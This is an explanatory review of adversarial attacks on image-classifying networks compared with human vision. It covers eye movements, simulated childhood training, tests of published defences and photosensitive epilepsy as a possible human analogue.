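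They tested this on small networks with 100 features and 20 units, trained to reproduce their input. When each feature appeared less often, the networks packed more features into the same units and generally became easier to attack, except when they arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, they found only indirect evidence. A tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features reproduced the activity of robust versions more accurately, which suggests less overlap. They couldn't change the overlap directly in a network of that size, so they couldn't show how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

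Superposition would explain the loss of accuracy because a robust network has to keep its features further apart and so can represent fewer of them. A large enough network might then be robust without losing accuracy, whereas a larger network would not help in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. The results for ViT-g/14 fit this explanation, but that network also trained on far more images, so we can't separate the effect of its size from that of its training data. We also can't tell from these results whether a brain has enough neurons to avoid harmful overlap between features.

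### Are people accurate enough to be a counterexample?

Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the objection that people are both accurate and robust. They reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Reznik and colleagues likewise write that networks have matched or exceeded human performance on ImageNet.

Human scores on ImageNet are hard to interpret because its 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Someone who confuses two terriers may never have learned the difference. A fair test of human vision would use people who know the breeds well, and also measure how easily an attacker could make them confuse similar breeds. An expert might rely on a slight difference in the coat or ears, which a small change to the image could hide or imitate.

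The impression that people are robust comes mostly from much easier distinctions, such as between bananas and crocodiles. Adversarial training also reduces networks' accuracy less on easy distinctions. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network sorted 90.3 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs into the right broad animal group, compared with 93.5 per cent for a standard network. Under attack with a budget of 0.005, it got 82.3 per cent right and the standard network 7.9 per cent. Human performance on broad categories is therefore weak evidence about whether robustness must reduce accuracy on a task with 1,000 fine categories.

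### Nobody has measured human accuracy under a direct attack

People's accuracy under attack is even less certain than their accuracy on unaltered images. Pal and colleagues describe human robust accuracy as very good but imperfect. However, experimenters have tested people with image changes computed on neural networks, and those tests can't show how many more mistakes a better attack would cause.

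*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* comes closest to giving a number for human robustness. Its three human judges averaged about 64 per cent correct on the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled the best network. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, they would have averaged 90.5 per cent over the whole set. The researchers point out that this doesn't show how people would do against attacks aimed at them. The figure is best read as an upper limit on these three people's accuracy at a budget of 8/255, since an attack aimed at them could only lower their accuracy as much or more.

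The researchers used GPT-4 as a fourth judge and accepted an image's original label if at least two judges, or one confident person, chose it. The 727 images that failed this test no longer fit their labels, which explains some of the human errors. A network that agreed with people about what these images show could score at most about 93 per cent on this set. An attacker who could try every change within the budget could probably make more images stop fitting their labels, so the true limit may be lower. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, and the human estimate from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent.

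This complicates the argument from widely separated categories. Every CIFAR-10 test photograph is at least 0.22 away from any training photograph in another category, yet a change of 0.031 can sometimes turn one into a picture of something else. A classifier built as in the proof by Yang and colleagues would keep the original label and score perfectly on the benchmark, but people would say the label was wrong. At this budget and image size, perfect robustness would sometimes mean ignoring a real change in what the picture shows.

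The same study trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and extrapolated the results. It predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90 per cent, close to the human estimate. The match may be partly luck, since the human figure depends on which pictures fooled one network. Reaching human performance with the methods tested would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the researchers used to train their best network.

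That network still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024. A modified version briefly seemed better, with 75.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, until a stronger attack reduced that to 73.1 per cent. The estimate of 90.5 per cent for people has never been tested in a comparable way, because nobody has computed an attack on CIFAR-10 images for a human target.

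## Do eye movements and a changing viewpoint protect human vision?

In a standard robustness test, a network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose, but a person's eyes sample the same picture unevenly and keep moving. Kriegeskorte suggested that an attack on a brain might work only if the image stayed precisely still on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. If he is right, people's apparent robustness may come partly from how they look at things, even if their brains have weaknesses like those of networks.

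### How the eye samples a picture

People see sharply only near the centre of gaze. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, say the sharp region covers less than 1 per cent of the visual field. Outside it, detail and colour fall off quickly. To see a whole scene in detail, people move their gaze in jumps called saccades, pausing for about a fifth of a second between them.

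The eye also moves during these pauses. It drifts slowly and makes small involuntary jumps called microsaccades. *Benchmarking Microsaccade Recognition with Event Cameras* (2025) describes these jumps as typically smaller than 1 or 2 degrees, and *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives a range of roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes (60 arcminutes make a degree). People can make out details of about 1 arcminute at the centre of gaze, so even the smallest of these jumps shifts the image on the retina by more than that.

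In the monkey experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, the pictures were 224 pixels wide and filled 8 degrees of the visual field, so each pixel was about 2.1 arcminutes across. At that size, a microsaccade moves the picture across the retina by between 1 and 47 pixels. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, put the spacing of receptors at the centre of the retina at 27 arcseconds, so nearly five receptors fit across each pixel. The picture also changes size and shape on the retina when a viewer leans forward or walks past.

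Eye movements and changes of viewpoint matter because an attack relies on many tiny changes that line up with a network's weights. If a network's score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights of equal size and random signs, shifting the attack pattern one pixel sideways would pair each change with a weight of unrelated sign. The attack would then typically have no more effect than random noise. Coarser patterns survive better. If the weights and the changes came in blocks ten pixels wide, the same shift would leave 90 per cent of the effect.

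Real networks usually apply the same weights at many positions, so a small shift weakens an attack less than this. But Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) argue in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* that networks learn to recognise objects at different positions and sizes, and that this tolerance does not extend to the patterns attackers add.

### Unpredictable gaze, averaging and looking again

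An attacker who doesn't know where a viewer is looking can't control the image on her retina. This makes an attack harder without making her brain more robust. With a fast enough eye tracker and display, the attacker could move the picture along with her eyes, and the protection would disappear. Eye movements therefore provide the kind of protection that the access view describes.

A brain may also combine evidence from several glances. This is a property of the brain, and it could help even against an attacker who knew exactly where she would look. Suppose she looks at a picture k times and averages the evidence for "crocodile". Let g_i be the gradient of the evidence from glance i with respect to the picture's pixel values. For small changes, the most that an attacker with an L2 budget ε can add to the average is

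$$\epsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\Big\|_2$$

If the gradients are equally long and at right angles, the attacker needs a change √k times as large for k glances as for one, or 2.8 times as large for eight. If the average cosine between them is 0.2, the change needs to be only 1.8 times as large for eight glances, and never more than 2.2 times as large for any number. An L-infinity budget, the kind used in the crocodile conjecture, can make averaging even less useful. When the glances fall on separate parts of the picture, the attacker can use the full budget in each part, so extra glances don't require a larger budget.

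An observer can also choose to look again, perhaps from closer up or from the side. This helps only if the attacker did not prepare for the new view. It helps less with photographs than with real objects, because walking around a photograph of bananas doesn't show their other side.

### A turtle that looks like a rifle from most angles

An attacker can prepare for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

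$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here t is a random view from a chosen range T, y* is the category the attacker wants, d measures how different the altered and original versions look, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. At each step, the attack draws a batch of random views, computes a gradient through each one and follows the average gradient. For a solid object, the attack changes the surface colours, and each view is a computer rendering of the object with a different angle, distance and lighting.

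The team first altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that the network would mislabel them even after rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, changes in brightness and added noise. On average, the network chose the team's intended category in 96.4 per cent of random views. For 200 simulated solid objects, the figure was 83.4 per cent. The team also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while moving around them. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and identified it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and identified it correctly in 10.

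Someone who photographed the turtle ten times and accepted the network's most common answer would almost certainly have concluded that it was a rifle. Looking again and averaging the results corrects mistakes only when they differ from view to view.

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger change to work across a wider range of views, and some of their changes were noticeable. Their method also isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen range. If the range is wide enough, no attack can work, because a "view" that replaced every pixel with a random value would destroy any pattern. But the views that people normally have of a turtle vary much less than that, and they didn't vary enough to protect the network. Movement therefore can't remove a weakness like the network's, though the turtle isn't evidence that brains have one.

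### Networks that look at pictures in glances

Researchers have built networks that imitate parts of this process, often hoping to make them robust. Many of the encouraging results come from tests using attacks that were not designed around how the network sampled the picture.

Luo and colleagues attacked three networks with the smallest changes that would fool them. Each network's top five answers included the right category for 78 to 87 per cent of the original photographs, but for only about 1 per cent or fewer of the attacked ones. Cropping the attacked photographs around the object raised this to between 78 and 83 per cent. When the researchers computed the attack on one crop, switching to another view restored accuracy to between 75 and 84 per cent.

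This was a weak test because the smallest change that fools a network pushes the picture only just across a boundary, and a slight disturbance may push it back. The attacks also did not account for the crop used in the final test. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still fool a network that already uses a particular crop, but point out that the defender can always choose a new one. Choosing a new crop stops protecting the network once the attacker plans for many crops at once.

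*Saccader* (2019) describes direct attacks on two networks that classify pictures through a series of glimpses. With an L-infinity budget of 2/255, slightly less than the crocodile conjecture allows, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 0.2 per cent for one network and from 66.6 to 0.9 per cent for the other. The attacks succeeded using gradients from the part that classified the glimpses, even though the part that decided where to look provided none.

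Reddy and colleagues also attacked their network by following gradients through its retina-like sampling, which was dense around one point and sparse elsewhere. The network averaged its scores over five fixed points of gaze. In one comparison, with a perturbation budget of 0.005, it classified 93 per cent of pictures correctly when the attack was computed on an ordinary network, but only 56 per cent when the attack was computed through the sampling. Running only the first attack would have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

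Uneven sampling still helped at small budgets. Against various attacks of up to 0.02, the network was as much as 30 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network, but the advantage disappeared at larger budgets. A network that averaged over five ordinary crops was consistently less robust than one that averaged over five retina-like samples, so the benefit did not come from taking several glances. Reddy and colleagues suspect that uneven sampling leads a network to learn larger-scale features, which are harder to disturb.

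Shah and Raj similarly suggest that constantly seeing most of the world blurred may teach the human brain to ignore fine patterns that attacks could exploit. They trained networks on pictures with blurred, less colourful surroundings, and these networks were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate on altered pictures than ordinary networks were. Adversarial training still gave better protection against attacks. If the brain does learn this from blur, a person would remain protected even when an attacker held the image still on her retina.

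More recent networks have produced broadly similar results. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that combines several scales of detail and fully processes only the patches it selects. The paper reports an average accuracy under attack of 33.3 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for an ordinary transformer. But that average includes a test with plain random noise, and accuracy fell to about 3 per cent under the strongest attacks. Nearly all the attacks used ten steps or fewer, and they could not follow a gradient through the yes-or-no choice of patches, so better attacks might lower the scores further. Akkaya and colleagues caution that their network is not a faithful model of the eye, since it has no blurred periphery tied to the point of gaze and no real sequence of eye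 movements.

*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) reports that networks using several points of gaze were two to three times as robust as an ordinary one, but only against attackers without access to their gradients. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) better supports the idea that looking again helps. Its agent moves to get a better view of an object carrying an adversarial patch, a visible sticker designed to cause a mistake. The agent remained the most robust of the systems compared even when the attack targeted the classifier and the defence together. However, moving may help less against a pattern that covers the whole object, like the one on the turtle, than against a sticker, which a new viewpoint can hide or reduce to a thin strip.

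### Imitating eye movements with noisy copies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that a person recognises a cat from a long stream of changing images, while a network learns to label a single sharp image. They propose that microsaccades make vision more robust, as well as keeping the image from fading. Their "ensemble everything everywhere" defence imitates this stream by giving a network four copies of each 32 by 32 photograph, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It shifts each copy at random by up to 3 pixels and adds noise and small changes in contrast and colour. A rule called CrossMax then combines predictions from the network's layers so that an overconfident prediction from one layer cannot determine the result.

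The reported accuracy under AutoAttack, without adversarial training, was about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, both with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was 5 percentage points better than the best existing defence.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence from its published code and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48 to 14 per cent. Their successive attacks on CIFAR-10 suggest which parts of the defence had been hiding the gradient. AutoAttack left accuracy at 61.8 per cent, and an ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps left it at 54.0 per cent. Computing the attack on a copy of the network that replaced CrossMax with a simple average reduced accuracy to 32.6 per cent. Averaging the gradient over random shifts and noise, as in the attack that produced the turtle, lowered it to 27.5 per cent. More steps, more random draws and a different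 loss lowered it to 11.3 per cent.

CrossMax therefore seems to have hidden more of the gradient than the simulated eye movements did, although the team tested only 100 images and the order of the steps affects how much each one appears to contribute. The random shifts increased the computation the attack needed, but an attacker who knew their range did not need to predict each shift.

| System | Did the attack account for the sampling? | L-infinity budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
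|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse network (*Saccader*) | Yes, except the choice of where to look | 2/255 | 70.1 | 0.2 |
| Retina-like sampling, ten categories (Reddy and colleagues) | Yes | 0.01 | 90.2 | 60.0* |
| The same network | Yes | 0.05 | 90.2 | 1.4* |
| Multi-resolution defence, AutoAttack (Zhang and colleagues) | Not adequately | 8/255 | 88.9 | 61.8 |
| The same defence, strongest attacks | Yes | 8/255 | 88.9 | 10.9 |
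| Transformer with selected patches (Akkaya and colleagues) | Yes, except the choice of patches | 8/255 | 81.9 | 3.1 |

*The attack counted as successful only if the right category dropped out of the network's top three answers.

### Simulated glances at a scene

Experiments on networks can't show whether a moving gaze protects a brain. Gaziv and colleagues had used altered photographs to push activity in monkeys' IT cortex in chosen directions, and they also tried this with a changing view. They photographed 12 scenes with a phone and cut eight crops from each to simulate glances. Each crop appeared for about 180 milliseconds, with 20 milliseconds between crops. The team computed a separate change for each crop, with all the changes for a scene meant to push six recording sites in the same direction.

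They repeated this for 11 directions, chosen so that the results would form the MIT logo when placed side by side, and the logo was recognisable in the recordings. A rapid change of view did little to protect these neurons. The average push was 2.9 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, compared with 3.2 when the team analysed its ordinary experiments in the same way.

The monkeys held their gaze on a central point while the pictures changed, so the researchers always knew roughly which image was reaching the retina. A real attacker would have to find that out. A trial continued as long as the gaze stayed within a window of at least 2.5 degrees around the central point, or about 70 pixels on pictures of this size. The monkeys probably moved their eyes much less than that, but the experiment did not lock the image to the retina, and the attacks still worked. An attacker apparently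 doesn't need the perfectly still image that Kriegeskorte thought might be necessary, at least for changes computed on robust networks.

The team also used its model to ask whether one fixed change, added to every picture, could push neural activity in a chosen direction. The model predicted an average effect of about zero, though the researchers did not test this in monkeys. If the prediction is right, an attacker could not control someone's vision by printing a faint pattern on her glasses. The attacker would have to track her gaze and compute a new change for each glance. The researchers typically used 5,000 steps to compute one change, so finishing within a 200-millisecond pause between eye movements would leave 40 microseconds per step. If the picture were still and known beforehand, the attacker could instead prepare changes for many gaze positions and use an eye tracker to switch between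 them.

An attacker might also avoid tracking gaze by altering a single picture so that it fools the person wherever they look, as the turtle fooled a network from most angles. The model's prediction doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one change added to many unrelated pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues came close to testing this on people. Their changes still affected networks after the picture was moved or resized, and slightly biased viewers who had no time limit. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's online experiment didn't keep people's eyes still either. Changes computed on robust networks caused about as many errors after 800 milliseconds of viewing, long enough for a few eye movements, as after 100. Eye movements therefore seem to offer little protection against changes that large, but they might protect more against changes small enough to test the crocodile conjecture.

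Experimenters could test this with an eye tracker that moves the picture with the viewer's gaze. They would use a surrogate that includes a model of the retina to compute small changes to photographs, then show the altered photographs either locked to the gaze or on an ordinary screen. Each showing would have to be brief, because an image that stays still on the retina fades. If the changes misled people only when the picture was locked, human vision has weaknesses that eye movements normally hide. If the changes failed in both conditions, either the brain resists them without help from eye movements or the surrogate is not good enough to find changes that work.

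## Would human-like visual experience make networks as robust as people?

Shah and Raj suggest that constant blur at the edge of vision can teach the brain to ignore fine patterns. If so, childhood as a whole may teach it more. A network usually learns from a million or more sharp, unrelated photographs. A newborn sees at 20 feet roughly what an adult sees at 600, and is poor at detecting faint contrasts and colours. Over the following months, the baby's vision sharpens while it watches objects move, turn and pass from hand to hand in a continuous scene. According to the experience hypothesis, this kind of visual experience makes people robust and would make an ordinary network robust too. The rival explanation is that evolution built the protection into the brain's circuits.

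Early experience affects human vision. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites research on children who began to see with fairly sharp vision after cataract surgery. These children can tell faces apart by single features but miss changes in how the features are arranged. That research didn't test adversarial attacks, so the evidence on robustness comes from networks.

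### A simulated childhood

The developmental visual diet, a training method published in 2025, filters each picture to match what a person of a given age could see. It combines decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In the main version, each pass through the training pictures represents two months of age, so the filtering reaches adult vision about halfway through the 300 passes.

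Three things change with age. The first is blur, which for a picture 224 pixels wide starts with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels and shrinks to 0.3. Colour also increases gradually from grey. For contrast, the method splits the picture into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes every pattern whose power is below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is age in months, P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, and C_t is contrast sensitivity, which rises to 1 in adults. The main version sets β to 0.0001 and λ to 150. Early in training, the filter removes faint texture and leaves strong outlines, and by adulthood it removes nothing.

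The developers mostly used ResNet-50 and compared it with an identical network trained on unfiltered pictures. They also tested other convolutional networks, vision transformers, and three photograph collections ranging in size from 0.28 to 1.5 million images. The method made networks rely on shape nearly as much as people do when shape and texture conflict, as in the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Filtering contrast alone produced this preference. Showing the stages in random order produced a weaker one.

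The networks were also more accurate than ordinary ones on damaged pictures. The tests covered 16 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression. At high severity, the networks were about twice as accurate on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as missing pixels. As blur increased, their accuracy fell in roughly the same way as that of 20 human volunteers.

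Accuracy under the strongest projected gradient descent attack rose from 11 to 39 per cent. It rose by similar amounts under two single-step gradient attacks, from 17 to 40 per cent and from 13 to 32 per cent. But the budget for the strongest projected gradient descent attack was only 0.001, a tenth of what the crocodile conjecture allows and about a sixteenth of the 4/255 common in ImageNet tests. On the scale from 0 to 255, that is a quarter of one step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

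These attacks were too weak to show human-like robustness. Every change within a budget of 0.001 is also within the conjecture's budget of 0.01, so the network's accuracy at the larger budget can be at most 39 per cent and is probably far lower. Hidden gradients are less of a worry here than with many defences, because the filters apply only during training and the trained network is an ordinary one. The developers also report gains against "black-box attacks", but these were random noise that was not optimised to fool the network.

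The visual diet's developers compared it with adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The adversarially trained networks held up well against attacks that used their gradients. The visual diet did better on random noise and most natural damage, and took less than a quarter of the computing time. Its developers call it a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which is reasonable for random noise and natural damage such as snow, but the tests don't support that claim for optimised attacks.

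### Why surviving a snowstorm is not enough

Researchers use the word "corruption" for image damage such as fog, noise and compression. Standard tests apply a fixed list of about 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, whatever the network's weaknesses, whereas an attack searches for the worst change to each picture.

If a score is a simple weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, random noise typically moves it about 1/388 as far as an optimised change of the same L2 size. The strongest noise in the visual diet tests had an L2 size of 100, so at that ratio it would move the score about as far as an optimised change of size 0.26. A network could therefore tolerate very heavy noise and still fail after a change too small for anyone to see.

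Learning from blurred pictures protects a network against only some attacks. Suppose a network averaged every 8-by-8 block of pixels and ignored all finer detail. It would still receive 2,352 values, and the averaging would not weaken a change that was uniform within each block. Among such changes, the best attack would be about 48 times as effective as a random change of the same size.

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) measured both kinds of robustness in the same networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs that were strongly blurred for the first 13 passes, less blurred for the next 27 and mostly sharp for the remaining 160. They kept mixing in some blurred pictures so that the network would not forget what it had learned from them. They then attacked the networks using projected gradient descent with an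 L-infinity budget of 2/255. This is nearly eight times the largest budget for this attack in the visual diet tests, but it allows about the same L2 change as in those tests because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small.

| Training method | Errors on corrupted pictures (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.6 | 54.3 |
| Blurred pictures first, then sharp (Raj and Gandhi) | 17.6 | 50.4 |
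| Smoothing the network's internal signals instead of the pictures | 27.9 | 46.2 |
| Blends of two photographs | 19.0 | 68.0 |
| Adversarial training | 16.3 | 21.0 |

Blurring images early in training removed more than a quarter of the errors on corrupted pictures but barely reduced the attack's success. Training on blends of photographs improved performance on corrupted pictures but made attacks easier, while smoothing the network's internal signals made attacks harder but worsened performance on corrupted pictures. Adding early blur to adversarial training gave no further protection against attack and raised errors on unaltered photographs from 6.2 to 9.0 per cent.

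The order of the pictures also mattered less here than the comparison with infancy suggests. When Raj and Gandhi blurred a fifth of the pictures throughout training, the error rate on corrupted pictures fell to 18.0 per cent, almost as low as with the staged version.

### Fifty-two networks and ninety people

Larger training sets, though less like a child's visual experience, had already brought networks close to human accuracy on altered images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of these images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and several kinds of noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, giving 85,120 answers in all. Most of the networks that approached or exceeded human accuracy had trained on at least 14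 million images, and one had trained on 940 million. Training set size mattered more than network design.

Similar accuracy did not mean similar mistakes. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of images by chance alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

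$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two observers agreed on 84 per cent of images, their error consistency would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. People shared many more errors with one another than with most networks. On five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. On the other 12 they did not, so the networks had probably become robust in a different way from people.

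Five of the 52 networks compared had adversarial training of different strengths. Random damage hurt the networks with stronger training more, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut the five networks' accuracy by 50 per cent. But Raj and Gandhi found that adversarial training helped against corruption on tiny photographs, so the effect seems to depend on the pictures and the training. The comparison of the 52 networks did not include optimised attacks.

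People's reliance on shape rather than texture is weaker evidence of their robustness than it first appears. Wichmann and Geirhos use it to argue for the crocodile conjecture, and the adversarially trained networks might seem to support them, because the stronger their training, the more they preferred shape. But networks trained on the visual diet preferred shape even more strongly than an adversarially trained one, and their accuracy was still at most 39 per cent at a tenth of the conjecture's budget.

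### Through a child's eyes

The visual diet changes how pictures look but not what they show, since the networks still learn from collections of separate photographs. Head-camera videos show that young infants instead see many simple, high-contrast edges, such as those of lights and ceiling corners, according to Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants*.

Researchers have trained networks on such videos. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) describes the best-known collection, SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 31 months. The child with the most video contributed 194 hours, perhaps 2 per cent of that child's waking hours. The recordings also start after the months when vision is poorest, and a camera doesn't blur the scene as an infant's eyes do.

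*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) reports that networks trained on these videos reached 65 to 70 per cent of the performance of one trained on all of ImageNet. They were also more sensitive to backgrounds and surface details, the opposite of what we would expect if human-like visual experience made networks robust. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adds what adults said to the children, using about 181,000 short clips paired with speech.

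Cai and colleagues combined more features of infants' visual experience. Their networks learned without labels from videos of objects filmed from all sides, as colour and sharpness gradually increased. The training also rewarded networks for representing neighbouring views of an object similarly. The team scored errors on corrupted pictures relative to an older network, AlexNet, whose score is 100. Gradual colour, gradual sharpness and continuous views each gave a score of about 85 to 87 alone, and together they gave 72.

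Seeing an object's other sides seems to matter. In a longer version of the training, the score was 58 with real neighbouring views but 73 when the team replaced them with warped copies of a single view. Real views show parts of the object that warping one photograph cannot reveal.

The team then trained networks on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child. For a ResNet, the infant-like start and continuous views raised accuracy on the child's own surroundings from 55 to 63 per cent and lowered the corruption score from 86 to 77. But accuracy on silhouettes fell from 54 to 41 per cent, with only three categories to choose from. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that toddlers recognise silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures. None of Cai and colleagues' ten sets of test images involved an adversarial attack, so the fullest imitation of infancy so far does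 not show whether such training makes networks more resistant to attacks.

### Could the protection be inherited?

An experiment can separate the effects of experience and circuitry by varying each while holding the other fixed. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) did this with CIFAR-10. Its special circuit consists of oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbours toward a common rhythm. Its special training teaches a network to predict one altered view of a picture from another before it learns any labels. The paper tested robustness using a version of AutoAttack designed for networks with random components, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

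| Network | Ordinary training: % correct under attack | Predictive training first: % correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Oscillators | 65.0 | 76.6 |

On these figures, most of the robustness comes from the circuit, and the training helps only when the circuit is already there. However, the direct attack on the full system was not as strong as possible, as Habibi and colleagues acknowledge. Images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the system's accuracy further, to 70.6 per cent, and an attacker with full access could have used them. The oscillators also start in random states and update repeatedly, and both features have hidden gradients from attackers in earlier defences. Letting each oscillator rotate in four dimensions instead of two raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 92 per cent but reduced accuracy under attack to almost zero, and nobody yet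 knows why.

A second candidate is a circuit found in real eyes. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) credits the retina's gap junctions, which are electrical connections between neighbouring cells, with making perception more robust. Three models based on biological vision, trained with random black and white specks, got 70 to 79 per cent of pictures right under a one-step attack and 69 to 85 per cent under projected gradient descent, which takes many steps. Two of the three did better against the many-step attack. If both attacks had the same budget, Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of hidden gradients, because extra steps should make an attack stronger.

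These experiments don't establish that people inherit robustness, and the two explanations overlap. Genes largely determine when a baby's eyes and brain mature, so the blurry early vision that the experience hypothesis relies on is partly a product of evolution.

### What would success or failure show?

If an ordinary network trained on visual experience like a child's withstood strong white-box attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.01 or more, human-level robustness would seem learnable from data, without special circuits or adversarial training. This would support the view that human brains lack adversarial examples by showing how a brain could become robust, but researchers would still have to show that human brains learn the same thing.

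Failure would be harder to interpret, because today's simulated childhoods leave out most of a real one, including nearly all the hours of looking and the child's own choice of what to pick up and turn over. People who had cataracts as infants could provide a more direct test, because they missed the usual period of blurry vision. If early blur protects against attack, it should take smaller changes of the kind Gaziv and colleagues used to mislead them than to mislead others who recognise unaltered photographs equally well. Even then, the missing blur might not be the cause, because early blindness affects vision in many ways.

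The results so far also show that a network can acquire several human strengths, such as reliance on shape and tolerance of blur and noise, without gaining much protection against optimised attacks. On the access view, human vision also has these strengths without much protection against such attacks.

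## Can a crafted image disrupt the brain outright?

The attacks described so far are meant to change what someone reports seeing. An image can also stop the brain from working normally. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or bold striped patterns can trigger a seizure, a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain that may cause jerking, a blank stare or loss of consciousness. Such images are an obvious candidate for a human counterpart to adversarial examples.

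### Who is at risk

About 1 in 4,000 people have photosensitive epilepsy, according to *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022). Many more have a photoparoxysmal response, an abnormal brain reaction to flashing light, without having a seizure. Doctors test for it by flashing a lamp while recording the brain's electrical activity through the scalp with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Estimates of its prevalence in the general population range from 0.3 to 8 per cent, and one study found it in 8.3 per cent of 743 healthy children.

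Photosensitivity is most common in adolescents, and about twice as common in females as in males. It is also strongly inherited. If one identical twin has the abnormal response, the other nearly always does too. Most people don't grow out of it, according to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024), which cites a long-term study where 70 per cent of people remained photosensitive.

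Doctors rarely test people who have never had a seizure, so many of those at risk don't know it. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* describes a patient with no known history of epilepsy who had a seizure during a standard eye test that uses flashing light.

### From flicker to seizure

Researchers don't fully understand how flicker causes a seizure. Fisher and colleagues conclude that visual cortex has to respond strongly and its neurons have to fire in step. Stripes that drift steadily across a screen are unpleasant to look at and produce a large response, but apparently not the synchrony that leads to a seizure. Safety advice still covers these stripes.

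Each part of the visual cortex handles one part of the visual field, so flashes that fill more of the view excite more cortex. An abnormal discharge begins when synchronised excitation covers more than a critical area, whose size differs from person to person. The discharge can then spread from the back of the brain toward the front. Covering one eye reduces the risk, but closing both eyes generally does not, because bright light passes through the eyelids.

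A very simplified model shows why the same flashes can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Suppose neurons excite one another, so that each unit of activity produces g more units a moment later, while the eyes keep supplying an input I. If g is below 1, the activity settles at

$$a = \frac{I}{1-g}$$

With g at 0.5, the activity is twice the input, and with g at 0.9 it is ten times as large as the input. If g reaches 1, the activity never settles. Inhibitory neurons normally limit this kind of feedback, but they may limit it less in photosensitive people, whose visual cortex tends to respond more strongly than other people's to the same stimulus. In computer models of visual cortex with impaired inhibitory connections, strong stimulation can cause one group of neurons to dominate the others.

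Some of the evidence about synchrony comes from gamma oscillations, rhythmic activity in the cortex at roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second. Hermes and co-workers concluded that the images that evoke these oscillations are also the most likely to trigger seizures (Medical Xpress, *Why some images trigger seizures*, 2017). Winawer, a member of the team, says the link is specific to gamma oscillations and doesn't hold for the overall rate at which neurons fire. Lowering a pattern's contrast, or making stripes more like plaid, weakens the oscillations and may make a design safer. Regularity also matters, since small breaks in a pattern greatly reduced the gamma response in an experiment that Foster and Bartoli discuss in *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations* (2022).

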